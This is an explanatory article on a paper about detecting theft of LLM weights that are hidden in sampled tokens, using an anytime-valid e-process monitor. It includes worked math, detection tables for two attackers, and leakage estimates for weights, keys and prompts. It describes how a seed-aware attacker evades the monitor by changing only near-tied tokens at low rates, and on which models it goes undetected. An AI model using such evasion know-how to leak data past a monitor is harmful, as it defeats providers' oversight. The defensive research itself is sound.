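Rinberg and colleagues left open how a provider should combine evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with an e-process, a running score that the provider can check after every reply. Warr, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both papers.

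The monitor records whether each reply contains a mismatch with a margin above a certain size. Recording whether a reply contains any mismatch would be nearly useless, because 41 to 87% of honest replies did, depending on the model. The size of the margin is more informative because a tiny rounding difference can change the winner when the seed puts two tokens almost level, but rounding seldom explains a mismatch when one token is far ahead. Honest mismatch rates fell from roughly 10–40% at the closest margins to below 0.1% at the widest.

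The score works like the money of a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest, at odds that would be fair or worse if it were honest. It starts at 1. After each reply,

new score = old score × (1 + bet × (event − honest rate)),

where "event" is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 5% of honest replies contain the event and the bet is 3. A reply with the event multiplies the score by 1 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.85, and a reply without it by 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3.85 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

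If the server tampers with its output and the event rate rises to 20%, the average gain in the logarithm of the score is

0.20 × ln(3.85) + 0.80 × ln(0.85) ≈ 0.14 nats per reply.

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. Since ln(200) is 5.3, this takes about 38 replies. If the rate stays at 5%, the score's logarithm falls by about 0.087 per reply, and after 38 replies the score is typically around 0.04.

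As with Wald's running score, the probability that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. But the e-process doesn't require knowing in advance how often a dishonest server would cause the event. The monitor estimates the rate from earlier replies and uses it to set the next bet. A poor estimate delays the alarm but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the monitor fixes each bet before observing the result. In the example, the best possible bet is about 3.2, so a bet of 3 delays the alarm very little.

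The provider also doesn't know which margin will be most revealing, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues kept seven scores with different minimum margins and raised the alarm when their average reached 200. If only one score grew, it would have to reach about 1,400, which would take 52 replies in the example instead of 38.

The provider must measure the honest rate during a period when it knows the server is clean. For each model, the researchers used 125 replies to choose the margins and another 125 to measure how often each event occurred. They used a cautious upper estimate of each rate, allowing a 0.5% chance that any of the seven estimates was too low. This brings the total limit on false alarms to 1%.

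With so little data, the cautious estimate makes the method less sensitive. An event that never occurred in 125 replies would still get an upper estimate of about 5.6%, and an intruder who kept the event below that rate would be unlikely to be caught. If the event were still absent after 12,500 replies, the estimate would fall to about 0.06%. A commercial provider could easily collect that many, so the test probably understates how well the method works with more data.

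The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, because new hardware, a software update or a change in what customers ask could alter the honest rate. The 1% limit applies to each monitored server separately.

### Two kinds of intruder

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two attackers. The weaker one chooses the tokens but doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the replay will produce. It often makes substitutions where one token was far ahead of the others. The stronger one knows the seed and changes only tokens that were nearly tied, where honest mismatches are common.

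For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 replies from the same 250 test replies. They tested the stronger attacker at three leakage rates, the lowest between 0.007 and 0.010 bits per token and the highest between 0.030 and 0.047.

| Model | Weaker attacker: median replies before the alarm | Stronger attacker caught at the lowest rate | At the middle rate | At the highest rate |
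|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised a false alarm. However, all 1,000 honest streams for a model reuse the same 250 replies, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. The mathematical guarantee is better evidence, if its assumptions hold.

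The results for the stronger attacker depended mainly on how noisy the honest server was. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the other two models, including more at wide margins. Both use a design that sends each token through only part of the network. A small rounding difference may change which part a token goes through, and so affect the result more. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

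A provider can put an intruder on its main server in the weaker position by generating the random numbers in a separate component that the server can't read. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an intruder took over the whole server.

An alarm tested for comparison went off at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' "dangerous" category. It never caught the weaker attacker, but it went off in 98 to 100% of honest streams. The attacker always chose from the model's top few tokens, which counted as suspicious at worst. Honest servers sometimes draw an unlikely token, which counted as dangerous if the replay did not match it.

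Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them, but it shows why their scores need to be pooled.

Both attackers rely on a receiver who gets log-probabilities from the API along with the text. Many providers no longer return these, so the receivers in the experiment would not work against them, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that an intruder could use a slower method that needs only the text.

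### A terabyte and a key

The middle setting for Qwen3-32B hid 0.0258 bits in each token. At that rate, a terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits, would take

8 × 10¹² / 0.0258 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

A service that returned ten million 500-token replies a day would need about 170 years to send the hundreds of billions of replies this attack requires. A service that returned a terabyte of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, would need about three and a half years. The monitor caught this attack after a median of 85 replies, long before a useful share of the weights could have leaked. It never caught the stronger attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that test covered only 250 replies, which is little evidence of whether the monitor would catch a theft that took hundreds of billions.

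A 256-bit key would take only about 10,000 tokens to leak, or 20 replies of 500 tokens. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, warned about this problem in *Covert Channels*. They imagined a channel where the first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. Its long-run rate is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message in 15 units. They argued that a limit on the rate isn't enough for short secrets, and that a security standard should also specify how long a leaked message may be, and how quickly and accurately it may leak.

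The monitor is too slow to protect a key. Multiplying the average reply length by the leakage rate gives a rough estimate of how much each attacker could have sent before the median alarm. The weaker attacker could have sent about 130 bits with Llama-3.2-3B and between 470 and 740 bits with the other three models. The stronger attacker, at a leakage rate of 0.0258 bits per token, could have sent about 980 bits, or nearly four keys. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stronger attacker could have sent eight keys in 250 replies without an alarm.

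These estimates assume that the provider replays every reply. If it checks only one in 1,000, about 1,000 times as much data leaks before the alarm is raised. For the weaker attacker on Qwen3-32B, that would be around 90 kilobytes, a negligible share of a terabyte but enough to hold almost 3,000 keys.

Limits on the leakage rate therefore protect the weights but not small secrets. A provider can keep its keys off the server that runs the model, but not its customers' prompts, because the model has to process them. A confidential 100-word prompt holds about 500 bits, which the stronger attacker could hide in 39 replies.
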